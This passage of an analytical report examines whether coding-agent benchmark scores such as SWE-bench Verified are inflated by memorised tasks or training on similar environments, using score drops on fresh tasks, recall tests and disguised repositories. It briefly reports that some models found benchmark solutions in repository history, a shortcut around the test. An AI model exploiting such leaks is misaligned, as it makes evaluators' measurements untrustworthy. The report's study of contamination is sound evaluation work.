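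Some of the March and April tasks are also older than GPT-4.1, which is dated 14 April 2025. If the model had trained on those too, the true inflation on the January tasks would be larger than the comparison suggests.

### Higher scores after the cutoff

In some experiments, agents did better on tasks from after the model's knowledge cutoff. *SWE-bench Multimodal* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) collected 619 tasks from 17 JavaScript projects, each with an image in the issue or the tests. It split the 517 test tasks at GPT-4o's cutoff of October 2023 and compared three systems built on that model. SWE-agent M could use a browser and take screenshots, Agentless JS located the fault and then repaired it in a fixed sequence, and the retrieval system answered from a selection of the project's files.

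| System with GPT-4o | Before cutoff | Before cutoff, reweighted | After cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent M | 11.0% | 27.6% | 47.1% |
| Agentless JS | 3.0% | 3.1% | 5.9% |
| Retrieval | 5.0% | 13.6% | 41.2% |

The middle column reweights the older results to the newer tasks' mix of projects. The adjustment matters a lot because SWE-agent M resolved 51.9% of all tasks from the mapping library OpenLayers but only 1.5% of those from the design system Carbon. Eight of the 13 tasks from 2024 come from OpenLayers. Reweighting explains nearly half of SWE-agent M's rise, but every system still did better on tasks from after the cutoff.

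Yang and colleagues reasonably conclude that the dates give no evidence of leaked solutions, but the remaining rise in scores is hard to interpret. The percentages after the cutoff are consistent with a group of only 17 tasks, which would give SWE-agent M's 47.1% a standard error of about 12 points.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose cutoff is April 2024, provides a rough control. In SWE-agent M, its score rose from 13.3% on tasks from 2023 to 46.2% on tasks from 2024, while GPT-4o's rose from 20.0% to 53.8%. Claude may have been trained on some of the 2024 tasks and GPT-4o should have been trained on none, yet both scores rose by about 33 points, so the 2024 tasks were probably easier for these systems. However, only 13 of the tasks are from 2024, so each success adds almost 8 points to the score.

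*Agentic Harness for Real-World Compilers* (2026) found a similar pattern in bugs from the compiler project LLVM. In both harnesses tested, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did better on issues fixed after the models' release. For one harness, the paper suggests that the later group may contain fewer medium and hard issues. For the other, mini-SWE-agent, expert reviewers rejected every patch that had passed the tests, so the apparent improvement came entirely from incorrect fixes.

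Sorting tasks by difficulty helps, but it leaves even fewer in each group. *FIRE-Bench* (2026) gave agents 40 tasks that required them to rediscover a published research finding. On the easy tasks, an agent running o4-mini scored 64.6 out of 100 on those from before the model's cutoff and 42.1 on those from after it, which looks like contamination. But its scores rose from 28.7 to 33.7 on the medium tasks and from 12.2 to 20.1 on the hard ones. With GPT-5, the scores on easy tasks from after the cutoff have a reported spread of zero, presumably because there was only one such task.

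### Why a flat line does not rule out environment targeting

The design compares a model with itself, so it can detect only advantages that differ between old and new tasks. In simplified form, a model's score on older tasks is a + f + m, where a is its general ability, f is what it gained from practising the benchmark's format, and m is what it gained from having seen those particular tasks. Its score on tasks from after the cutoff is a + f, so the difference between the two scores is only m.

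For example, suppose a model resolves 30% of a suite's tasks both before and after its knowledge cutoff. Its developer then trains it on thousands of environments that use GitHub issues, Python projects and hidden tests, and its score rises to 50%. If none of the training tasks are in the suite, the model scores 50% on both sides of the cutoff. The comparison still shows no drop, even if much of the 20-point gain would disappear on work in another format.

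Adding a control model doesn't help. If the control had no such training, f is a constant gap between the two models, so the subtraction cancels it along with the difference in ability. Familiarity with particular projects also cancels when the same projects supply tasks from before and after the cutoff.

Scores can stay flat across the knowledge cutoff even when a model has memorised tasks, because reinforcement learning may have included some tasks from after the cutoff. Comparing tasks from before the cutoff with tasks from after the model's release avoids this problem but leaves a smaller sample.

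Scores also commonly stay flat across the cutoff in other fields. *Test of Time* (2025) tested pairs of models from four families, with a different cutoff for each model in a pair, on mathematics and physics questions from a 26-month period. It found no decline after the cutoff and questions how much researchers can infer from this kind of comparison.

The March 2025 release of DeepSeek-V3 scored almost the same on both SWE-rebench slices, but it scored 18.4 points lower on the spring tasks than on SWE-bench Verified. Both results could occur if the model had memorised Verified tasks or practised on the 12 projects in SWE-bench, which would inflate its Verified score but leave its scores on the two slices level. A difference in difficulty between the two benchmarks would produce the same pattern, as SWE-bench-Live's steady quarterly scores also illustrate.

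## Working out which models drop most

Environment targeting predicts that models of similar ability will lose different amounts on fresh tasks, so testing for it requires comparing drops between models. The cleanest published comparison is still from Badertdinov and colleagues in 2025. They ran seven open-weight models on SWE-bench Verified and on the SWE-rebench tasks from March and April of that year, five times each and in one harness. They chose open models from 2024 and early 2025 because they judged the risk of leakage from Verified to be higher for those models.

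### Seven open models on three scales

There are three common ways to express a drop:

- Points: the old score minus the fresh score.
- Share lost: the drop in points divided by the old score.
- Log-odds: the odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and the drop is the natural logarithm of the old odds minus that of the fresh odds.

In the table, the figures after "±" are run-to-run standard errors.

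| Model | Verified | March–April 2025 tasks | Points | Share lost | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, March 2025 | 39.7% ± 0.35 | 21.3% ± 0.98 | 18.4 | 46.3% | 0.89 |
| DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 | 35.2% ± 0.52 | 21.9% ± 1.44 | 13.3 | 37.8% | 0.66 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.1% ± 0.66 | 11.2% ± 0.47 | 6.9 | 38.1% | 0.56 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 16.0% ± 0.79 | 12.2% ± 1.69 | 3.8 | 23.8% | 0.32 |
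| Qwen2.5-72B | 11.3% ± 0.35 | 9.3% ± 1.26 | 2.0 | 17.7% | 0.22 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 8.8% ± 0.48 | 5.3% ± 0.38 | 3.5 | 39.8% | 0.54 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 4.9% ± 0.46 | 3.2% ± 0.77 | 1.7 | 34.7% | 0.44 |

For the March release of DeepSeek-V3, the odds fell from 0.397/0.603 = 0.66 to 0.213/0.787 = 0.27, a log-odds drop of ln(0.66/0.27) = 0.89. That model has the largest drop on every scale, but the order of the others varies. Llama 4 Scout is fifth in points, second by share lost and fourth in log-odds, while the December release of DeepSeek-V3 is second in points and fourth by share lost.

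The scales give different results because they weight drops by weak and strong models differently. A fall from 90% to 80% and a fall from 20% to 10% are equal in points and, in this case, in log-odds (0.81), but the weaker model has lost half its score and the stronger one only a ninth.

The right scale for comparing drops depends on what caused them. If a model has memorised 25 of the 500 Verified tasks, and would otherwise have failed those 25, its score rises by 5 percentage points whether it is weak or strong, so percentage points suit drops caused by memorisation. Impossible tasks in the fresh set lower every model's score by the same fraction, so their effect is best measured as the share of the score lost. Log-odds suit fresh tasks that are harder by the same amount for every model. Since the researcher is trying to find out the cause, a ranking that holds on only one scale is weak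 evidence of which models drop most.

Scout's second place is also fragile. Its fresh score of 5.3% amounts to five or six tasks out of about 105. If it had solved one more task per run, it would have lost 29% instead of 40% and ranked fifth by share lost.

The whole table fits a uniform drop, in which every model loses the same proportion of its Verified score. The seven fresh scores add up to 63% of the seven Verified scores. If each model had kept exactly 63% of its Verified score, the fresh scores from top to bottom would have been 25.0%, 22.2%, 11.4%, 10.1%, 7.1%, 5.5% and 3.1%. The largest gap between these and the actual scores is 3.7 points, for the March release of DeepSeek-V3, and the standard error of a 21% score on 105 tasks is 4 points. All the other gaps are also within one standard error. A fresh set in which 37% of the tasks were impossible would produce this pattern without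 any targeting. The test is weak, because with so few tasks it would also fail to detect moderate differences between the models.

### Do the two DeepSeek-V3 releases differ?

The two DeepSeek-V3 releases are the natural test case because they score almost the same on the fresh tasks. Their drops differ by 5.1 points (18.4 versus 13.3).

The standard error of that difference, from run-to-run errors alone, is √(0.35² + 0.98² + 0.52² + 1.44²) = 1.85 points, which puts the difference 2.8 standard errors from zero. This is convincing evidence only that the releases would differ again if someone reran them on the same tasks.

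The choice of tasks adds far more noise. Including it gives each drop a standard error of about 4.6 points. If the two drops were independent, their difference would have a standard error of about 6.5 points, so a difference of 5.1 points would be less than one standard error. The actual standard error is smaller because both releases attempted the same tasks. A hard batch lowers both scores and has little effect on the difference between them. For 5.1 points to reach two standard errors, this overlap would have to remove more than four fifths of the variance. Two releases of one model may well agree closely enough for that, but only the task-by-task results could confirm it.

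Adding the January tasks brings the sample to 222 tasks from January, March and April. On these, the later release leads by 1.1 points, compared with 4.5 on Verified, so the difference between the two releases' drops shrinks from 5.1 points to 3.4. The later release may have seen some of the January tasks, which would make its drop look too small. Even so, the evidence that DeepSeek's three months of extra training mainly raised the Verified score depends on a few tasks.

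The March release also has the largest drop in pass@5, falling 25 points from 57.4% to 32.4%. The December release fell from 51.0% to 31.4%. The March release's drop rules out the possibility that it could still solve tasks in unfamiliar code and had only become less consistent at them.

### Two reported drops from 2026, recalculated

Reports of far larger drops circulated in early 2026. MiniMax M2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company MiniMax, supposedly fell from 80.2% on Verified to 39.6% on SWE-rebench, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from 80.8% to 51.7%. Both comparisons combine scores from different evaluators. *React-ing to Grace Hopper 200* (2026), a comparison of open coding models, identifies the 80.2% as MiniMax's own figure. The 80.8% appears on an aggregator page, CodeSOTA's *SWE-bench Verified Agentic*.

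The two fresh scores come from AI-Radar's *SWE-rebench GLM-5, MiniMax M2.5 e Opus dominano le consegne di gennaio 2026* (2026), which covers SWE-rebench's January 2026 batch of 48 tasks. Opus 4.6 scored 51.7% on SWE-rebench's common harness. Wizwand's *Software Engineering on SWE-rebench January 2026 (test)* (2026) lists 52.9%, which AI-Radar attributes to Anthropic's own agent, Claude Code. Both models came out in February, so every January task is older than the models and neither score is strictly clean.

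For tasks from 1 February to 1 March 2026, SWE-rebench's own leaderboard gives much higher scores: 54.6% for MiniMax M2.5 and 65.3% for Opus 4.6. Independent runs of Verified give lower ones than the developers do. Vals AI ran both models in mini-SWE-agent and got 74.2% and 78.2%, while the SWE-bench team's run, as Willison reports it, has 75.8% and 75.6%. The drop therefore depends heavily on which figures a researcher subtracts:

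| Source of the Verified score | SWE-rebench batch | MiniMax M2.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | January 2026 | 40.6 points | 29.1 points |
| Developer | February 2026 | 25.6 points | 15.5 points |
| SWE-bench team | February 2026 | 21.2 points | 10.3 points |
| Vals AI | February 2026 | 19.6 points | 12.9 points |

Changing the sources halves MiniMax M2.5's drop and cuts Opus's by more than half, but MiniMax still drops 7 to 12 points more than Opus in every row.

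The change of batch matters most. Nine models have scores in the common harness for both January and February, and all nine scored 13 to 21 points higher in February. The February tasks may have been easier, but the SWE-rebench team also lifted the step limit that month and changed its prompts and some of its problem statements. No one has published a run of the January tasks under the February rules, so how much each change contributed is unknown.

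### Nineteen models in one window

The February batch allows a wider comparison, covering nineteen models that have both a score in SWE-rebench's common harness and a Verified score from Vals AI in mini-SWE-agent. The harnesses differ, but both are minimal and neither comes from a model's developer. An asterisk marks the eight models that are certainly older than every task in the batch, because SWE-rebench was already testing them before February.

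| Model | Weights | Verified | February 2026 tasks | Points | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash* | Closed | 75.0% | 52.5% | 22.5 | 30.0% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | Open | 73.8% | 51.9% | 21.9 | 29.7% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | Closed | 78.0% | 58.2% | 19.8 | 25.4% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | Open | 74.2% | 54.6% | 19.6 | 26.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Closed | 77.4% | 60.7% | 16.7 | 21.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Closed | 78.8% | 62.3% | 16.5 | 20.9% |
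| GPT-5.2 Codex | Closed | 72.4% | 56.8% | 15.6 | 21.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | Closed | 78.2% | 62.8% | 15.4 | 19.7% |
| Devstral 2* | Open | 62.8% | 48.8% | 14.0 | 22.3% |
| GLM-5.1 | Open | 76.4% | 62.7% | 13.7 | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Closed | 78.2% | 65.3% | 12.9 | 16.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | Open | 70.0% | 58.5% | 11.5 | 16.4% |
| GPT-5.2* | Closed | 75.8% | 64.4% | 11.4 | 15.0% |
| GLM-4.7* | Open | 69.4% | 58.7% | 10.7 | 15.4% |
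| Claude Sonnet 4.5* | Closed | 70.0% | 60.0% | 10.0 | 14.3% |
| GLM-5 | Open | 71.4% | 62.8% | 8.6 | 12.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2* | Open | 67.6% | 60.9% | 6.7 | 9.9% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking* | Open | 60.2% | 57.4% | 2.8 | 4.7% |
| gpt-oss-120b* | Open | 33.6% | 33.3% | 0.3 | 0.9% |

Gemini 3 Flash, the two MiniMax releases and GPT-5.3 Codex have the four largest drops, whether measured in points, share of score lost or log-odds. The choice of scale matters less than it did in 2025, because most of these models have similar Verified scores.

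Noise limits how finely anyone can rank the models by score drop. With only 57 fresh tasks, one model's drop has a standard error of nearly 7 points, and the standard deviation of the drops across the nineteen models is 6. Because the models attempted the same tasks, they share part of that error, which cancels out when they are compared. So the spread may not be all noise, but a researcher can't say much about the order of models a few places apart.

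Settings also differ between the two columns for some models. Vals AI ran GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning effort and SWE-rebench ran it at medium, which widens its drop. The figure for gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, could easily be wrong in either direction. In December 2025 the SWE-rebench team found that high-effort reasoning nearly doubled this model's resolved rate, so a difference in effort between the two runs would outweigh any real drop. Kimi K2 Thinking would show a small drop if it had simply performed badly with the command-line-only harness on Verified.

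In the table, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2 come close to a controlled comparison. Both are older than the fresh tasks, and they score within a point of each other on Verified. They also have similar success rates at each task length. According to Vals AI, Gemini 3 Flash resolves 88% of the Verified tasks that would take a person under 15 minutes, 72% of those that would take up to an hour and 38% of those that would take one to four hours, while GPT-5.2 resolves 89%, 72% and 38%. If the February tasks were only longer or harder, the two models should have lost about the same amount, yet Gemini 3 Flash scored 12 points lower than GPT-5.2 on them.

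The twelve-point gap is about seven tasks, or 1.3 standard errors if the two scores were independent. The pass@5 figures, 68.4% for Gemini 3 Flash and 73.7% for GPT-5.2, differ by only three tasks. Much of Gemini's extra drop therefore comes from tasks that it solves on some attempts and not on others. Practice on Verified tasks could produce that pattern by making a model solve them more reliably, but so could a general weakness at finishing work in SWE-rebench's harness.

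The evidence of targeting is slightly stronger for the MiniMax models. Of the eight models with fresh scores in both months and a Verified score from Vals AI, MiniMax M2.5 had the largest drop both times, 34.6 points in January and 19.6 in February. Its successor, M2.7, dropped even more in February. Both models' training data may have included some of the tasks in these batches, which would have made their drops smaller.

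A developer's name predicts little about the size of the drop. DeepSeek's model had the largest drop in the 2025 table, while DeepSeek-V3.2 has one of the smallest in 2026. The nineteen models in 2026 lost 19% of their combined Verified score, against 37% for the seven models in 2025. The benchmark's rules, its tasks and the source of the Verified scores all changed in between, so the smaller loss is not evidence that inflation has declined.

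GPT-5.5 came out too late for the February batch. Its two scores from TheWinCentral, 58.9% and 62.7%, probably belong to the spring 2026 batch, since AI-Radar lists GPT-5.5 among the models in that update. Vals AI reports 82.6% for GPT-5.5 on Verified, so the drop is 20 to 24 points. That is larger than GPT-5.4's drop, but the tasks differ, and the effort settings may too.

The newest models score so similarly on Verified that the score adds almost nothing to the comparison. On Vals AI's table, Claude Opus 5 reaches 97.0%, DeepSeek V4 Pro 96.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol 96.2%. Ranking such models by their drop in points is nearly the same as ranking them by their fresh score, lowest first. Log-odds have the opposite problem, because they exaggerate small differences near 100%. A model at 97% leads one at 95% by 0.53 in log-odds, which is more than the drop of several models in the 2025 table, though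 the two are only ten tasks apart.

### Do open-weight models drop more?

In the February 2026 scores, closed models dropped more on fresh tasks than open-weight ones. The nine closed models lost an average of 15.6 points (21%) and the ten open ones 11.0 points (17%). Among the eight models that are certainly older than the tasks, the three closed ones dropped by 14.6 points on average and the five open ones by 6.9. The 2025 table and the MiniMax figures may suggest that open models lose more, but the 2025 experiment can't support that because it included no closed model on Verified.

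January gives a different answer. For the eight models with scores in both months, the average drops from the Vals AI scores are:

| Group | January 2026 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Five open models | 28.1 points | 10.6 points |
| Three closed models | 24.7 points | 11.4 points |

The open models (the two Kimis, GLM-4.7, GLM-5 and MiniMax M2.5) dropped further than the closed models in January and slightly less in February. The January gap also depends on which closed models are counted. Adding Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, which SWE-rebench also tested on the January tasks, raises the closed models' average drop from 24.7 to 27.3 points, almost level with the open models' average. Because the difference changes sign between the two months, and the batches had 48 and 57 tasks, these results don't support a general rule about open models.

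The old step limit may explain part of the January gap. Open models in this period tended to take many small steps, and the SWE-rebench team observed that GLM-4.6 hit the 80-step limit about twice as often as GLM-4.5. After the team lifted the limit, the open models with scores in both months (including Qwen3-Coder-Next, which has no Verified score from Vals AI) gained an average of 17 points, compared with 13 for the closed ones. A limit that cuts off attempts in the fresh set but not in the developers' own Verified runs would make open models' Verified scores look inflated even if they were not.

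Using developers' own scores also makes open models look worse relative to closed ones. For the two open models that have both scores, the developer's Verified figure is about 6 points higher than Vals AI's (80.2% against 74.2% for MiniMax M2.5, and 77.8% against 71.4% for GLM-5). For five closed models, the gap is between 2 and 4 points. Google's figure for Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, is 80.6% (marked as self-reported by Steel.dev, a leaderboard aggregator), against 78.8% from Vals AI. Starting from developers' figures therefore adds about 3 points to the apparent disadvantage of open models. Two open models are a very small sample, and these gaps may reflect reasoning settings more than harnesses.

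The way the SWE-rebench team picks tasks may also exaggerate the score drops of weaker models, many of which are open. In a 2026 conference talk, Badertdinov explains that people check the final tasks for solvability and for "sufficient challenge", since a task that every model solves doesn't help tell models apart. Suppose every model solves 10 of 100 candidate tasks and the team removes those 10. A model that solved 70 of the original 100 now scores 60 out of 90, or 66.7%, and loses 3.3 points. One that solved 40 now scores 30 out of 90, or 33.3%, and loses 6.7 points. Verified had no such filter, so the weaker model appears to drop further even though neither was trained on anything relevant.

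Badertdinov also says that frontier laboratories, which he does not name, have trained on the original SWE-rebench dataset, with its thousands of ready-made environments. This is a reason to doubt the closed models' scores, because such training would raise a model's fresh score and shrink its drop. Open developers can use the same public dataset, however, and nobody outside the companies knows which of them did.

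Contamination also affects closed models on Verified itself. *BenchChecker* (2026) identifies the benchmark tasks that a model has probably seen, removes them and recalculates the scores of the ten best submissions. On Verified, these scores fell by up to 11.8% of their original value. Seven of the ten submissions used Anthropic's Claude 4 models, and each lost between 8% and 11%, regardless of the agent used. On Multi-SWE-bench, which covers other programming languages, the loss reached 55.9%.

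For a model at 70%, a relative loss of 8–11% is 6 to 8 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 dropped 10 points between Verified and the February tasks, so if it behaves like the models in that study, tasks it had already seen could account for most of its drop. *BenchChecker* also found that scores fall more on hard tasks than on easy ones once the contaminated cases are removed, and attributes this to models relying more on memory as problems get harder. The comparison doesn't establish whether open models would lose more, since most of the Verified submissions it examined use one closed model family.

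Later, more demanding benchmarks do show open models further behind. In July, the data company Snorkel AI (2026) reported that Claude Opus 5 solved 62.1% of tasks on a single attempt on its Senior SWE-Bench, and described the open models Kimi K3 and MiniMax M3 as "last-gen performance at low cost". On Verified, Kimi K3 scores 93.4%, only 3.6 points behind Claude Opus 5 and nearly 5 points ahead of the closed Claude Opus 4.8. The larger gap on Senior SWE-Bench may not mean that Kimi K3's Verified score is inflated, because Verified hardly separates the best models any more and a harder benchmark would spread them out in any case. Opus 4.8 also did much worse than its successor on Senior SWE-Bench. Snorkel AI calls Opus 5's score a 40% improvement, which puts Opus 4.8 at about 44%, half its score on Verified.

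### GPT-5.5 and the switch to DeepSWE

A change of benchmark can also help a closed model. In mid-2026, Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-Bench Pro with DeepSWE in both its general Intelligence Index and its Coding Agent Index, according to *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt*. This in effect replaced an old set of tasks with a fresh one. The leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had scored close together on SWE-Bench Pro. On DeepSWE, GPT-5.5 scored 70%, 16 points ahead of its nearest rival from another company, as ProPakistani's *New benchmark ends competition among leading AI models* (2026) reported at the launch.

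With 113 tasks, the standard error of a 16-point lead is at most about 6.4 points, so the lead is probably real. GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex agent should therefore have moved up against its rivals when Artificial Analysis made the change. Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Indexの方法論* lists DeepSWE as one of three equally weighted benchmarks in version 1.5 of the Coding Agent Index, so a 16-point lead on DeepSWE is worth about 5 points in the index.

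How far GPT-5.5 in Codex rose is harder to establish. The 70% comes from mini-SWE-agent, whereas the index also tests commercial agents. Artificial Analysis has since revised the index again. Its *Coding Agent Benchmarks* page lists FrontierCode-AA 2.0, Terminal-Bench 4.1 and SWE-Atlas-QnA-AA as the components, so DeepSWE is no longer included. GPT-5.5's higher place in the index shows only that it lost less than its rivals in the switch, or gained more. A composite of three benchmarks can't show how much a model dropped on one of them.

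The scores of individual models are more informative. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.4 scored 57.7% on Pro, and CAIS used OpenAI's results for that model to check its own set-up. BestAITools' *New AI coding benchmark exposes major flaws in industry standards*, a weak source that lists the launch results, gives the model's DeepSWE score as 56%. That is a drop of less than 2 points, although DeepSWE's solutions need about 5.5 times as much code. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small closed model, scored 39% on Pro and zero on DeepSWE.

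Haiku's result shows the limits of all three scales. It solved none of the long tasks, so it lost 39 points, or 100% of its score, and its drop in log-odds is infinite. A small model can fail every long task without having learnt anything special about the short ones, so Haiku's drop is weak evidence that its Pro score was inflated.

The larger Claude models sometimes found Pro's solutions in the repository history, as VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard, crowns GPT-5.5* (2026) also reports. They can't do that on DeepSWE, so part of the change in their scores has nothing to do with training. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 54% on DeepSWE, and some of its gap with GPT-5.5 may come from losing a shortcut that OpenAI's models had mostly not used. Measuring the rest would require rerunning both model families on Pro with the later history removed.

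## Telling memorised tasks from training on similar environments

A score drop that remains after every correction for harness, difficulty, faulty tasks and noise still doesn't show what the developer did. The model may have memorised the benchmark's tasks, learned the 12 SWE-bench projects unusually well, or trained on thousands of environments in the same format. The difference matters to users. Memorised answers don't help with new work, while knowledge of one project, such as Django, helps people who work on it. Practice at repairing Python projects from a written issue helps with a good deal of real work, though perhaps not with other kinds of programming.

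### What each kind of training predicts

An established benchmark and one fresh set aren't enough to separate these explanations. The comparison across the knowledge cutoff split a model's score on old tasks into general ability (a), memory of those tasks (m) and practice in the format (f). Adding knowledge of the projects (r) gives

a + m + r + f

Two further sets of tasks help separate memorisation from training on similar environments. For the first, a researcher renames, reorders and rewords parts of the old tasks so that the code behaves exactly as before but no longer looks familiar. The second contains fresh tasks in a different format, such as building a new feature instead of fixing a reported bug.

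| Set of tasks | Memory of the tasks (m) | Knowledge of the projects (r) | Practice in the format (f) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old tasks | Helps | Helps | Helps |
| Old tasks, disguised | Mostly lost | Mostly lost | Helps |
| Fresh tasks, same format, other projects | No help | No help | Helps |
| Fresh tasks, another format | No help | No help | Mostly lost |

In an invented example, model A has a = 45, m = 15, r = 5 and f = 5, and model B has a = 25, m = 5, r = 15 and f = 25.

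| Set of tasks | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Old tasks | 70% | 70% |
| Old tasks, disguised | 50% | 50% |
| Fresh tasks, same format | 50% | 50% |
| Fresh tasks, another format | 45% | 25% |

Both models score 20 points lower on the fresh tasks than on the old ones, so the drop alone doesn't distinguish them. But half of model B's score on the fresh tasks comes from practice with the format, and fresh tasks in the same format can't reveal that.

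The two models differ only in the last row, where the tasks are in another format. Those tasks also differ in length, programming language and grading, so difficulty is again a possible explanation for model B's 25-point drop. Comparing it with model A helps, since harder tasks should lower both scores, but a model can be weak at long tasks for reasons unrelated to practice on short ones.

None of the four sets separates memory of the tasks from knowledge of the projects, because the disguise removes both. Separating them requires fresh tasks from the old projects, on which model A would score 55% and model B 65%. SWE-bench-Live contains some such tasks, but the 4-point advantage that Zhang and colleagues found on them was too small to tell from chance.

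### Asking a model to recite the tasks

A more direct way to look for memorised tasks is to ask the model about them without showing it the code. OpenAI did this automatically in February 2026. For each SWE-bench Verified task, GPT-5 received the task's identifier, description, gold patch and tests, and then had 15 turns to try to get the same information from another model.

GPT-5 could change the instructions, the question and the opening words of the other model's answer, and it adapted its approach to what had worked so far. After each turn, a judge model assessed how much new, task-specific information had appeared and rated the contamination from none to strong. Because GPT-5 had the answers and could reveal them, a second judge checked the strong cases for hints that gave away too much. People then reviewed the strong examples that OpenAI published.

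The three models under test were GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. OpenAI picked them to avoid reasoning models and acknowledges that they probably differ a good deal in capability. It published one strong example for each:

- GPT-5.2 saw part of one sentence about Django making a needless database query when a username is missing. It named the right class and method and produced the exact condition that the fix added.
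- Claude Opus 4.5 saw a one-line description of a change to astropy, an astronomy library. It named the file and the method, and quoted the comment and the four lines of code that the fix removed.
- Gemini 3 Flash saw only a task identifier. It gave the corrected pattern for validating usernames in Django, along with the line numbers of the change.

These examples are less uniform than they look. OpenAI says that GPT-5.2 output the exact gold patch, but the model put the new condition at the top of the method, before the code that looks for a username under another name. The gold patch puts it after that code. The recalled version would therefore reject a login that supplied an email address instead of a username. GPT-5.2 also labelled its answer approximate.

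The Claude example is also consistent with knowledge of the project alone. The quoted lines were in astropy's public code before the fix, so a model that had read the old file could quote them without having seen the benchmark or the pull request. The Django examples are better evidence that the model had seen the fix, because the new condition and the new pattern did not exist before it, though the model could have learned them from a later version of Django.

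OpenAI doesn't report how many tasks each model could recite, so the test shows that contamination exists but not how many points it adds to scores. SWE-Bench Pro provides a rough control. The same procedure found fewer and milder cases there, and no model produced a complete gold patch word for word. GPT-5 is therefore unlikely to have been giving the other models the answers, since it would have done so on both benchmarks.

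Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran a recall test with human judges in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*. People split each issue into pieces ordered from vague to specific and revealed them to the model one round at a time, starting with the task's identifier and a few pieces. After each round, they checked the model's answer for details that had not yet appeared in the prompt. For every model tested, more than 65% of the Verified tasks showed clear evidence of a leak, and for more than 18% the model recalled parts of the patch or the tests.

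The 18% is more useful than the 65%, which includes tasks for which the model only named the right file or function. A model that knows Django well could often work that out from a vague description of the bug, so the 65% mixes memory of tasks with knowledge of projects.

A recall test is also unlikely to detect reinforcement learning on a task. An agent that practises a task by trial and error sees the issue, the code and its own attempts, but doesn't need to see the human fix. It could have solved a Verified task many times in training and still be unable to recite the gold patch. It would be even less likely to recite the patch if it had practised only on similar environments.

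### Disguising the repository

Chen and colleagues built a system called SchrodingerRepo to test how much the familiar appearance of a repository helps. It changes the old tasks at four levels:

1. One language model rewrites the problem statement, and another checks that no requirement has gone missing. A human engineer makes a final check.
2. A translator gives the project's own files, modules, classes and functions new names. Django's `QuerySet`, for example, might become `LedgerSuite`, and `Query` would become `Ledger` wherever else it appears. The translator converts what the agent reads into the new names and what the agent types back into the real ones, so the original code still runs underneath.
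3. The system shuffles the order of functions and classes within a file, but keeps any order that the code needs in order to load.
4. A language model rewrites the code around the bug in a different style without changing its behaviour.

For levels 3 and 4, Chen and colleagues ran the benchmark's tests on the disguised repository before any agent saw it. They kept a version only if every test that used to pass still passed and the tests for the bug still failed, which checked that the disguise hadn't broken the project or fixed the bug. To save computing time, they changed only code that the gold patch touches at both levels. Reviewers also compared 100 random samples from each level with the originals.

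The agents ran in mini-SWE-agent with at most 250 actions per task. The scores below are averages over three disguises of each task, made from different random seeds.

| Model | Original | Level 1: reworded issue | Level 2: new names | Level 3: reordered | Level 4: rewritten code | All four | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 44.6% | 37.2% | 43.0% | 43.4% | 36.2% | 8.4 |
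| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 46.8% | 40.4% | 43.4% | 44.6% | 35.6% | 11.2 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 70.8% | 66.8% | 72.0% | 70.0% | 66.8% | 6.0 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 56.7% | – | – | – | – | 42.3% | 14.4 |

The full disguise lowered every model's score. Models tested on all 500 tasks lost 6.0 to 11.2 points. Gemini lost 14.4 points, but it attempted only the 300 tasks that had shown the strongest leaks in the recall test. If it had lost nothing on the other 200, its drop over the whole benchmark would have been 8.6 points.

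New names account for most of the score drops, including all of DeepSeek's and 7.4 of the 8.4 points GPT-5.1 lost. Rewording the issue made no difference to either GPT model, which suggests the models weren't retrieving answers by matching an issue's exact text, although a model could probably recognise a reworded issue as the same one. The pattern fits knowledge of the projects better than memory of single tasks, but changing the names would disrupt both.

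The agents also took more actions under the full disguise, 76% more for GPT-5.4-mini and 116% more for DeepSeek. Over 80% of the extra actions were for exploring the repository by navigating, searching, reading and running small probes. In one Django task, the agent took 37 actions with the original names and 217 with the new ones, and submitted the same fix both times.

Disguising a task might make it harder even if the model has never seen it, so Chen and colleagues applied all four levels of disguise to 110 SWE-rebench tasks from March 2026, created after GPT-5.4-mini's release. The model scored 17.27% on both the original and disguised versions, and took only 8% more actions on the disguised ones. Chen and colleagues conclude that the disguise removes familiar cues without making the repairs themselves harder.

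### GPT-5.4-mini on three sets

GPT-5.4-mini is the only model in the experiment with scores on three of the four sets:

| Set of tasks | Score | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Verified, original | 46.8% | |
| Verified, disguised | 35.6% | −11.2 points |
| Fresh SWE-rebench tasks | 17.27% | −18.3 points |

If the disguise removed all the advantage of having seen the tasks or the projects, and didn't lower scores in any other way, then memory and familiarity explain 11.2 points of the 29.5-point drop, or 38%. The other 18.3 points are the gap between the disguised tasks and the fresh ones. Both sets look unfamiliar and use the SWE-bench format, so practice in the format should help on both, and the gap is probably there because the fresh tasks are harder or less sound. On this reading, most of the drop isn't due to inflated scores.

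The reading depends heavily on the fresh tasks as a control, and the model solved 19 of those 110 tasks (17.27%). On Verified, GPT-5.4-mini lost 24% of its score under the disguise. If the disguise had the same effect on any code, familiar or not, the fresh score would have fallen to about 13%, or 14 to 15 tasks. The claim that the disguise is harmless therefore rests on four or five tasks that the model did not lose. If ten of the 110 tasks changed result between runs, the difference between two runs would have a standard error of about 3 points, and the expected fall is only 4. Averaging over three disguises reduces this noise, but not enough to show whether the disguise is harmless.

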